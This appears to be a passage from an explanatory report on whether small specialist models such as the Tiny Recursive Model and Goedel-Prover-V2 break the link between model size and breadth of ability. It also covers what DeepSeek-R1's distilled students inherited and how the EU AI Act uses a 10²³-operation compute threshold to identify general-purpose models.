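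Later designs dropped more of the original structure. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), analyses of HRM suggest that its gains came largely from reusing the same layers, not from the hierarchy. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged TRM's answer and scratchpad into one memory. With a naive merge, the network memorised its training Sudokus, solving more than 99 per cent of them but only 52 to 57 per cent of new ones. Glass and colleagues prevented this by making part of the memory change slowly and reading the answer only from that part. With the same number of parameters and the same compute as TRM, their network beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

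Recursion may not be necessary either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, ordinary transformer for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM, which had trained for around three days on four much more powerful chips. Like HRM and TRM, Vakde's model has an identifier for each puzzle and trains on the test puzzles' worked examples. These shared features probably explain most of what all three models can do.

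### A separate network for each kind of puzzle

The Tiny Recursive Model is a method. Jolicoeur-Martineau used it to train one network on Sudoku, another on mazes and others on ARC, so no single network has all the scores published for the method.

The best design also differed between kinds of puzzle. For Sudoku, the best version used a simpler layer in place of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates distant parts of its input. It scored 87.4 per cent, against 74.7 per cent with attention. When trained on mazes, the simpler version solved none, while the version with attention solved 85.3 per cent. The simpler version also did worse on ARC-AGI-1, with 29.6 per cent.

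With a pass mark of 70 per cent, the Sudoku and maze networks are each competent at one task, and none of the ARC networks passes. DeepSeek R1 fails all three kinds of puzzle at that mark, so its breadth would be zero on a list of only these tasks. But it can translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions about history, which the puzzle networks cannot attempt because they can only output a grid.

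### An 8-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs

Goedel-Prover-V2 is a different kind of specialist, a general language model that its developers tuned to write proofs a computer can check.

The checker is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone states a theorem in Lean's notation and writes the proof as a series of steps. Lean verifies that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. For example, a proof that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even might treat separately the cases where the first number is even and where it is odd. If the proof left out one case, Lean would reject it and report what was still unproved.

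Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, examined a sample of problems from an earlier collection that models had failed to solve, and found that more than 80 per cent of the sample were faulty translations of the original mathematics. They therefore trained a separate model to translate problems into Lean.

An automatic checker lets a model make many attempts at a proof without anyone having to read them. The usual score, pass@32, is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts is a valid proof. If each attempt is independent and has a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem, the chance that at least one of 32 succeeds is 81 per cent. Even with a chance of one in a thousand per attempt, success is nearly certain within 8,192 attempts. A small model can therefore make up for being less reliable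 by trying more often, but not on tasks where nobody can easily recognise a correct answer.

### How the small prover was trained

Lin and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a general model from Alibaba. They first trained it on proofs generated by running the 7-billion- and 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on a large set of theorems. The small model later beat the 671-billion-parameter one. One reason it could do so is that Lean filtered out the failed proofs, so the small model learned only from correct ones.

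The researchers then taught the model to repair its mistakes, using examples in which a corrected proof follows a failed one and Lean's error messages. Next, they generated new problems of suitable difficulty. When the prover failed, Lean could extract the part it had not proved, which became an easier problem. A general model also wrote simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones.

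The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which Lean checked the proofs. Half of the practice was writing complete proofs, and half was repairing failed ones. The researchers used only problems that the model solved in some attempts, but no more than three-quarters of them.

With more training, the model succeeded more often on a single attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so 32 attempts together solved fewer problems. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the tuned model's weights with its pre-tuning weights.

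### The comparison with a model 80 times larger

The main test was miniF2F, whose test set has 244 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions. The table gives the percentage solved within 32 and within 8,192 attempts, as Lin and colleagues reported.

| Model | Parameters | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6 | 90.2 |
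| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4 | 88.9 |

With 32 attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model led the largest one by 2.2 points, or about five problems. With 8,192 attempts, it led by about three problems. These margins are small, but even matching a model 80 times larger would be remarkable. When the small model could revise each failed proof twice using Lean's messages, its score with 32 attempts rose to 86.7 per cent.

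The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in size. DeepSeek's large prover is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it does roughly five times as much computation per token as an 8-billion-parameter model.

Within each family, the larger prover did better. DeepSeek's scored 7 points higher at 671 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 3.5 points higher at 32 billion than at 8 billion. The two smallest models in the table differ by 9 points despite being nearly the same size, so the training recipe mattered more here than DeepSeek's 96-fold increase in parameters. More attempts could also make up for a smaller size. The 8-billion model reached 87.9 per cent with 1,024 attempts, about the same as the 32-billion model with 32.

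Lin and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model on PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from a difficult university competition. It solved 86 with 184 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek's large prover had solved 47 with 1,024. The published result on this harder test is for the larger Goedel model, so the evidence that 8 billion parameters are enough comes mostly from school-level problems.

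### What the tuning did to other abilities

Lin and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2 only on formal proofs, so their results don't show whether it can still do the other things Qwen3-8B could do. They averaged the tuned weights with the base model's to keep the proofs varied, and this may also have preserved some general ability.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder, another specialist, recalled fewer facts on AA-Omniscience than a general Qwen3 model about half its size, which suggests that tuning can weaken a model's other abilities. This is only one pair of models, and programming is a broader speciality than Lean, but it is reason enough not to assume that a tuned model keeps the breadth of its base.

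Other researchers use the prover as one part of a larger system. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) first has Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt a theorem directly. If that fails, other parts of the system do the general planning by looking up relevant results and breaking the theorem into smaller ones, which the prover then tries.

### How long specialists stay ahead

BloombergGPT, Bloomberg's language model for finance, is an early example of a specialist model whose lead was short. It was released in March 2023 with about 50 billion parameters, and about half its training data was financial text. According to *FinGPT* (2023), training took 650,000 hours of chip time and cost about $2.67 million, and the model beat existing ones by a wide margin on financial tasks such as judging the sentiment of news. *FinGPT* also warned that such a model would soon be out of date, because markets change and retraining is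 expensive.

General models caught up with BloombergGPT within months. Its published lead was over open models such as BLOOM, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before BloombergGPT came out. Later in 2023, researchers at JPMorgan and Queen's University in Canada tested GPT-4 on several public financial tasks, and it beat BloombergGPT on most of those for which both had scores. GPT-4 had no special financial training but was a far stronger model in general.

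Bloomberg tested its model on 42 general language tasks as well as 17 financial ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). Lin and colleagues did not publish a similar test of breadth for their prover.

On ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored below the best general models from the day it appeared, and the gap soon widened. In December 2025, two months after TRM's 7.8 per cent, the start-up Poetiq added its own software to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles for under eight dollars each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

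The ARC Prize contest requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, which should favour small models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85 per cent. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, which would have beaten every entry from the year before but was far behind the leaders.

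*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems the small networks competed against. Frieder started with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general open model with 176 billion parameters, and compressed it to fit the contest's chips. Several copies of the model independently write programs to turn each input into its output, then run and correct them. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the same leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training, so the score doesn't measure the effect of size alone.

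ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, removes the main advantage of the small networks. Its interactive games have no stated rules or goals, so there are no worked examples to train on. General models have made rapid progress on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for that model in September 2026, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 per cent on the same standard setup, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Because changing the surrounding software raised the score by about 30 points, a model's static properties alone can't determine its score.

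The dedicated theorem provers never outperformed all their rivals. In the same summer as Goedel-Prover-V2, ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 331 of the PutnamBench problems, almost four times as many as Goedel-Prover-V2, probably with much more computation per problem. By 2026, general models were doing mathematics well beyond school competitions. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That result can't be compared directly with a miniF2F score, but a small prover that still misses a tenth of that benchmark's school-level problems after 8,192 attempts is much less capable at mathematics.

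A specialist can still be cheaper to run than a general model that outscores it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built an ARC solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that fit the worked examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 0.0035 cents each. Someone who needs one narrow task done millions of times may still prefer a system like this.

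### Do the specialists break the link between size and ability?

If "larger models are more able" means that a model's size determines how well it does any given task, these results refute it. Case and Danger's solver has no learned weights, yet it scores higher on ARC-AGI-2 than every language model in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison except Grok 4. A model with few parameters can still perform excellently on a task it was trained to do.

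None of these specialists is evidence against the claim that, among models trained for general use, larger ones tend to do more kinds of task well, because none has been shown to be broad. A TRM network trained on Sudoku or on mazes can solve new puzzles, but only of that one kind, and a network trained on ARC can't attempt a new puzzle without further training. Goedel-Prover-V2 may have kept some of its base model's range, but that range would come from general pretraining, not from the tuning that made it a good prover.

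The models in these comparisons also differ in more than size. The ARC networks trained on the test puzzles' own examples, while the language models saw them only in a prompt. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from the outputs of the much larger model it was compared with, so its skill depends partly on that model's training compute, which isn't counted in its own total. When Lin and colleagues changed the size but kept the recipe roughly constant, the larger model performed better. TRM is an exception, because extra layers made it worse when training examples were scarce.

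The evidence therefore better supports the second reading, that size need not limit a narrow skill. But that evidence comes from tasks with exact, checkable answers and rules that take little space to store. Size does limit the recall of obscure facts, which is also a narrow skill, because the model has to store the facts.

A collection of narrow specialists could be broad. A thousand networks of 7 million parameters each would have 7 billion in total, fewer than the smaller version of Goedel-Prover-V2. But each network would need its own training examples, something would have to choose the right network for each request, and the total size would grow with every task added. The collection also could not do a task unless one of its networks had been trained for it.

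## Distillation: what DeepSeek-R1's smaller students inherited

Goedel-Prover-V2 learned partly from a much larger model's proofs. Developers also use this technique, called distillation, on general-purpose models, training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. Distillation makes breadth harder to predict from size or training compute, because the student's figures leave out everything that went into the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek documented an unusually clear case in January 2025, when it released six students of its reasoning model R1.

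### Two ways to learn from a teacher

In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. Ordinary pretraining shows a network only which token came next, while a teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives were. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that assigns a picture a probability of 0.9 for "dog", 0.06 for "wolf" and almost zero for "turtle". A student that matches these numbers learns that dogs look more like wolves than like turtles, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

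The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student is from the teacher:

KL = Σ p_T × ln(p_T / p_S)

Here p_T is the teacher's probability for a token, p_S is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The table shows a made-up example with three possible tokens after "The capital of Australia is".

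| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Loss on "Canberra" | | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence from the teacher | | 0.02 | 0.19 |

For student B, the divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.19, since the term for "Canberra" is zero. Ordinary training would give the two students the same loss, but distillation would correct B much more strongly.

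*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective as a weighted average of the ordinary next-token loss and the KL divergence. Developers often raise the "temperature", which flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, turning the teacher's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

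In the other form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it with the ordinary next-token loss. This passes on less information per token, but it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can split text into tokens differently. DeepSeek used this form because its students came from the Qwen and Llama families, which have their own vocabularies.

### How DeepSeek made the students

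*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of 804,745 samples. About 395,000 were mathematics problems, 211,000 were programming tasks, 10,000 were science questions and 10,000 were logic questions. An intermediate version of R1 answered each of these several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. The other 178,000 samples covered general requests such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek took many of them from the training data of V3, its earlier non-reasoning model.

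General requests made up 22 per cent of the samples, but their answers were short, so mathematics and programming made up about 92 per cent of the roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

The students had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The two smallest started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics. Two others started from general Qwen2.5 models and two from Llama models. DeepSeek trained each student on the samples two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

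The table gives the percentages DeepSeek reported. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, MATH-500 is a selection from MATH, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems. The row marked "no teacher" gives results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model after reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
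|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, no teacher | 32 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
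| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but lower on the science and programming tests. The 32-billion-parameter student scored within ten points of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on all four.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, measured Alibaba's own post-trained version of the 32-billion-parameter model at 16.7 per cent on AIME, or 5 problems out of 30, and 84.8 per cent on MATH-500. From that baseline, reinforcement learning without a teacher gave a little over half of the distilled model's gain on AIME, although it ran for more than 10,000 steps. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar difference with the 7-billion-parameter student. When every model had many attempts at each problem, the student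 solved more problems than its base model, but models trained with reinforcement learning alone did not.

### Students learn a way of working

Earlier students had much less success. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had closed little of the gap with it on tasks that the training answers did not cover heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy.

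Students of reasoning models also seem to learn mainly a style, but a useful one. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a 4-billion-parameter model answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave about 22,000 right answers and 26,000 wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong answers reached 97.7 per cent of the accuracy of students trained only on the right ones. The variety of problems also mattered little, since students did about as well with 128 answers to each of 500 problems as with 4 answers to each of 16,000.

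Li, Cao and colleagues damaged the training samples to find out which parts mattered. Their undistilled model averaged 56.7 per cent on four mathematics tests, and training on intact samples raised this to 66.3. Replacing 70 per cent of the digits with random ones still gave 62.0, although scrambling every digit ruined the model's performance. Shuffling two thirds of the reasoning steps gave 57.2, nearly eliminating the gain. The order of the steps, including the points where the teacher checks its work or abandons an approach, evidently matters more than the arithmetic in them.

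*ReJump* (2025) found a pattern that fits this explanation. On MATH-500 and an arithmetic puzzle, each solution a distilled model tried was less likely to be correct than its base model's, but the distilled model tried more solutions, and more varied ones, before answering.

If the students mostly learn a procedure, the benefit should reach subjects the teacher never covered. Yu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter base model only on mathematics. Its score rose from 46.1 to 52.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 19.8 to 29.4 on LiveCodeBench. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 16.2 to 29.6, but guessing would score 25, so much of that gain may come from learning to give an answer in the expected form.

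### Students that are too small

Small models can fail to learn a reasoning model's procedure. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 problems, using either a reasoning model's long working or the short working of an ordinary model of the same size. The Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.0 per cent on five mathematics tests after training on long working and 34.2 after short. The one with 32 billion averaged 73.0 after long working and 59.3 after short. Among the Qwen students, long working became the better training data somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

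*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes failures in which small student models imitate the form of long reasoning, repeating themselves or questioning their work over and over, and sometimes never give an answer.

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did much better than this would suggest. One likely reason is that its base was already a mathematics model. Li, Yue and colleagues found that a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model had less trouble with long working than a general one. DeepSeek also used more than 50 times as many mathematics samples.

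A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In their 2025 work on scaling laws for distillation, Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found that a teacher can be too large for its student, a problem known as the capacity gap. In 2026, He and colleagues saw signs of it. With their best method, a student with 1 billion parameters averaged 44.7 per cent on reasoning tests after learning from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, but 42.1 per cent after learning from a 13-billion-parameter one.

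### Results outside mathematics and code

DeepSeek published the students' scores only for mathematics, science and programming. In *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested all six students on 678 practical questions covering text understanding, information extraction, text generation, logical reasoning and task planning. They compared each student with the ordinary post-trained version of the same model. The table uses their published score bands to count how many of the five kinds of task each model passed before and after distillation.

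| Student | Pass mark 60 | Pass mark 75 | Pass mark 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 8B | 4 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 14B | 5 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 2 |
| Qwen 32B | 5 → 5 | 4 → 5 | 1 → 2 |
| Llama 70B | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 5 |

R1 passed all five kinds of task at every pass mark. At a pass mark of 75, the 14-billion-parameter model passed three both before and after distillation, but it gained logical reasoning and task planning and lost text understanding and information extraction. Counting the kinds of task passed would not reveal this change, and the average score changed only slightly.

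The two smallest models became broader. Their base models were so specialised in mathematics that the students learned a good deal about ordinary requests from DeepSeek's general samples. Even so, no student with 8 billion parameters or fewer passed anything at a threshold of 75. The questions were mostly in Chinese, which probably favoured the Qwen models, and another Qwen model marked the answers.

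Small students also did badly on logic problems that need almost no knowledge. After R1 came out, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) added results on variations of simple puzzles, such as how many sisters Alice's brother has. Most distilled models with 32 or 70 billion parameters answered between 40 and 60 per cent correctly, about as well as R1. The smaller ones scored below 20 per cent, and DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student scored lower than the others its size.

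Multilingual tasks are another weak point. After Li, Cao and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 of R1's answers, its ability to follow instructions barely changed, but its score on mathematics problems in several languages fell from 42.3 to 33.7 per cent. DeepSeek had optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and it sometimes reasoned in English when the question was in another language.

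The students probably trail R1 most on factual recall. R1 answered 30.1 per cent of SimpleQA's questions correctly, while the undistilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 5.4 per cent in Microsoft's tests. If distillation added no recall, the student of that size would score less than a fifth as high as R1 on SimpleQA, although it scores more than four fifths as high on each of DeepSeek's four tests.

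That estimate may be somewhat low, because reasoning before answering can improve recall, as it did for Kimi K2.5. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes most of this gain to the model bringing up related facts before it answers. DeepSeek's V3 base model scored 20.1 on SimpleQA, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from it using only reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, scored 30.3. A student could therefore beat its base on factual questions without learning any new facts.

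In a controlled experiment on recall, He and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more, with or without a 7-billion-parameter teacher. With standard KL distillation, the model averaged 36.1 per cent on reasoning tests, compared with 26.1 without a teacher, but its recall was 29.0 compared with 30.3. The teacher also had low confidence in most of the facts the student still lacked, so its probabilities reinforced the right answer only about half as strongly as the text did. The difference in recall was small and disappeared after post-training. When the student began from random weights, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. Distillation can therefore pass on facts, but DeepSeek's students were trained on R1's answers only after they had finished pretraining.

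DeepSeek published no results for the students on agent tasks, and their training gave them little chance to learn such tasks. Nearly all the training samples consisted of a single question and answer. R1 itself could not use tools such as search engines, and it was only modestly better than V3 at repairing software, scoring 49.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified against V3's 42.0.

### Adding the teacher's compute

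Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their regression because a student's training compute doesn't include its teacher's. One could instead add the two together, and DeepSeek's models are documented well enough to try this.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training data at 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and 14.8 trillion for V3, the base of R1. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb for pretraining (6 × parameters × tokens), it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If every Qwen2.5 model trained on all 18 trillion tokens, the base of the 32-billion-parameter student took about 3.5 × 10²⁴, slightly more than V3, and the base of the 1.5-billion-parameter student took about 1.6 × 10²³.

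Adding the teacher's compute to the larger student's roughly doubles the total. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, that adds 0.11 units of capability, or about three points on Epoch AI's current scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, three points would raise a score of 16.7 per cent to about 27. The student scored 72.6 on AIME, so the teacher's compute explains little of the gain.

For the smallest student the total rises about twentyfold, to 3.5 × 10²⁴, the same as the compute of the 32-billion-parameter base alone. Going by this corrected figure, the two should be about equally capable. They nearly are on MATH-500, where the student scored 83.9 per cent and the undistilled 32-billion-parameter model 84.8, and on AIME the student is ahead. But on LiveCodeBench the student scored 16.9 and the larger model 48.9, though different teams ran those tests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, with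 a pass mark of 75, the student passed none of the five kinds of task and the larger model passed four. The corrected figure therefore underestimates the student on the skills that DeepSeek taught most heavily and greatly overestimates it on the rest.

Another option is to count only the operations the teacher used to generate the samples. At two operations per active parameter per token, 4.3 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a ten-thousandth of the teacher's own training compute. Including discarded answers would multiply this several times, but the total would still be too small to change any prediction. A regulator who wanted to include distillation in a compute threshold would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of about 10,000.

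It is also unclear which models' compute should count toward a student's total. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. If it did, a full count of the student's compute would include some of OpenAI's.

Busbridge and colleagues' scaling laws predict a student's loss from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the teacher's loss, rather than the teacher's compute. Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, when a teacher already exists or will serve many students. Someone who has to train a teacher for a single student would usually do better to spend the compute on the student. But these laws predict loss on text for students that learn from the teacher's probabilities during pretraining. DeepSeek's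 students learned from R1 during post-training, and pretraining loss doesn't measure what they learned then.

Cai and colleagues' framework, which gives each skill its own starting level in each model family, seems better suited to these students. A forecaster could use it to treat them as a separate family with a high starting level in mathematics and an ordinary one in factual recall. Size would then predict how the students differ from one another. It already does this fairly well, since their LiveCodeBench scores rise from 17 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 57 per cent at 32 billion. But the forecaster would have to test some of the students on each skill before setting the starting levels.

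## The European Union's compute threshold and a proposal to test generality directly

DeepSeek's student models raise the question of whose training compute counts toward a model's total, and in the European Union the answer can have legal consequences. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The Act defines these models by what they can do, but the European Commission, which enforces the duties, uses training compute to judge which models qualify.

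### The legal definition

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. This definition is close to breadth of competence, but the Act does not list the tasks or set a pass mark. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

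The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also mention static properties. Recital 97 bases the definition on a model's functional characteristics, above all its generality. But recital 98 accepts that parameter count could also help to establish generality. It says that models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself, as a model does when it predicts the next token. Recital 99 adds that large generative models are a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can produce many kinds of content.

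A company that supplies a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

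### The line at 10²³ operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission would apply the definition. The Commission ruled out a precise list of tasks and abilities as unworkable because general-purpose models vary too much. It wanted a test that companies could easily apply themselves, so it chose an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text.

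The number comes from recital 98. The Commission wanted one threshold to cover both model size and amount of data, and judged 10²³ operations typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. By the rule of thumb for pretraining compute, a model of that size reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's annex lists eight unnamed models of roughly this size to justify the figure. Three of them show that the compute threshold and the recital can give different results.

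| Model in the annex | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | At least a billion parameters | Above 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Yes | No |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | No | Yes |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |

Model A is more than six times as large as model C, but only C is above the EU's compute threshold, because C trained on eleven times as much text.

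The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations. The final guidelines raised this to 10²³ and added the condition about outputs, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explained that universities and non-profit groups had trained several of the models behind the lower figure only for research. At about the time of the change, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

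The condition about outputs reflects the Commission's view that language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output, because the model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission also included image and video generators because they can serve many different purposes, although it accepts that they are usually narrower.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and says it may take benchmarks into account in future. Its guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

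The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the articles on such models' obligations. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only how the Commission reviews voluntary codes of practice. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Three days later, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²³ operations.

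### Which operations count

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For the 10²³ criterion, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's weights. The higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations uses a cumulative count that also includes generating synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The cumulative count excludes compute used to generate publicly available data, run failed experiments, test safety or train a teacher model for distillation.

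The operations that R1 used to write the samples for DeepSeek's students would count towards the cumulative total, but those used to train R1's base would not. Neither counts towards the 10²³ criterion. The students' Qwen and Llama bases were all well above 10²³ operations anyway, except the smallest, which was just above it at about 1.6 × 10²³.

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design, using the rule of thumb, or from the chips it used. The chip method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ operations. Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent, so this model's actual compute could be above or below the threshold.

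The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer's choice of precision can change the total counted toward the legal threshold without changing what the model can do.

As a guide, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. A model can change a lot below that level. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers using about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute behind the Qwen base model it started from, yet the student did far better at competition mathematics than Alibaba's own post-trained version.

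Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour instead. An evaluator would compare the ability profiles of the original and modified models, or their answers to each question. The amount of compute or data used in the modification could be an easier substitute, but only after experiments had shown that it predicts the change in behaviour.

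### Models above the line that are too narrow

The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model above the line is not general-purpose if it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose if it can. Most of the published examples are of the first kind. Each is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

- A model that only transcribes speech produces text, so it meets the criterion, but it does one narrow task.
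- The same goes for models that read text aloud or compose songs from a written prompt that includes the lyrics.
- A model that only increases the resolution of images, or fills in damaged parts of them, is also too narrow.
- A model that plays chess or forecasts the weather fails the condition about outputs, whatever its compute.

These cases are easy because everyone can see that transcription is one task. Goedel-Prover-V2 is harder. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and it writes formal proofs, which are code. The Commission treats code as text, so Goedel-Prover-V2 meets the criterion. Whether it is too narrow depends on how much of Qwen3's general ability survived the tuning, which its developers did not test. The guidelines contain no procedure for finding out. In a disputed case, the Commission would therefore have to fall back on the definition by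 behaviour that its compute threshold was meant to replace.

### Higher thresholds in Europe and the United States

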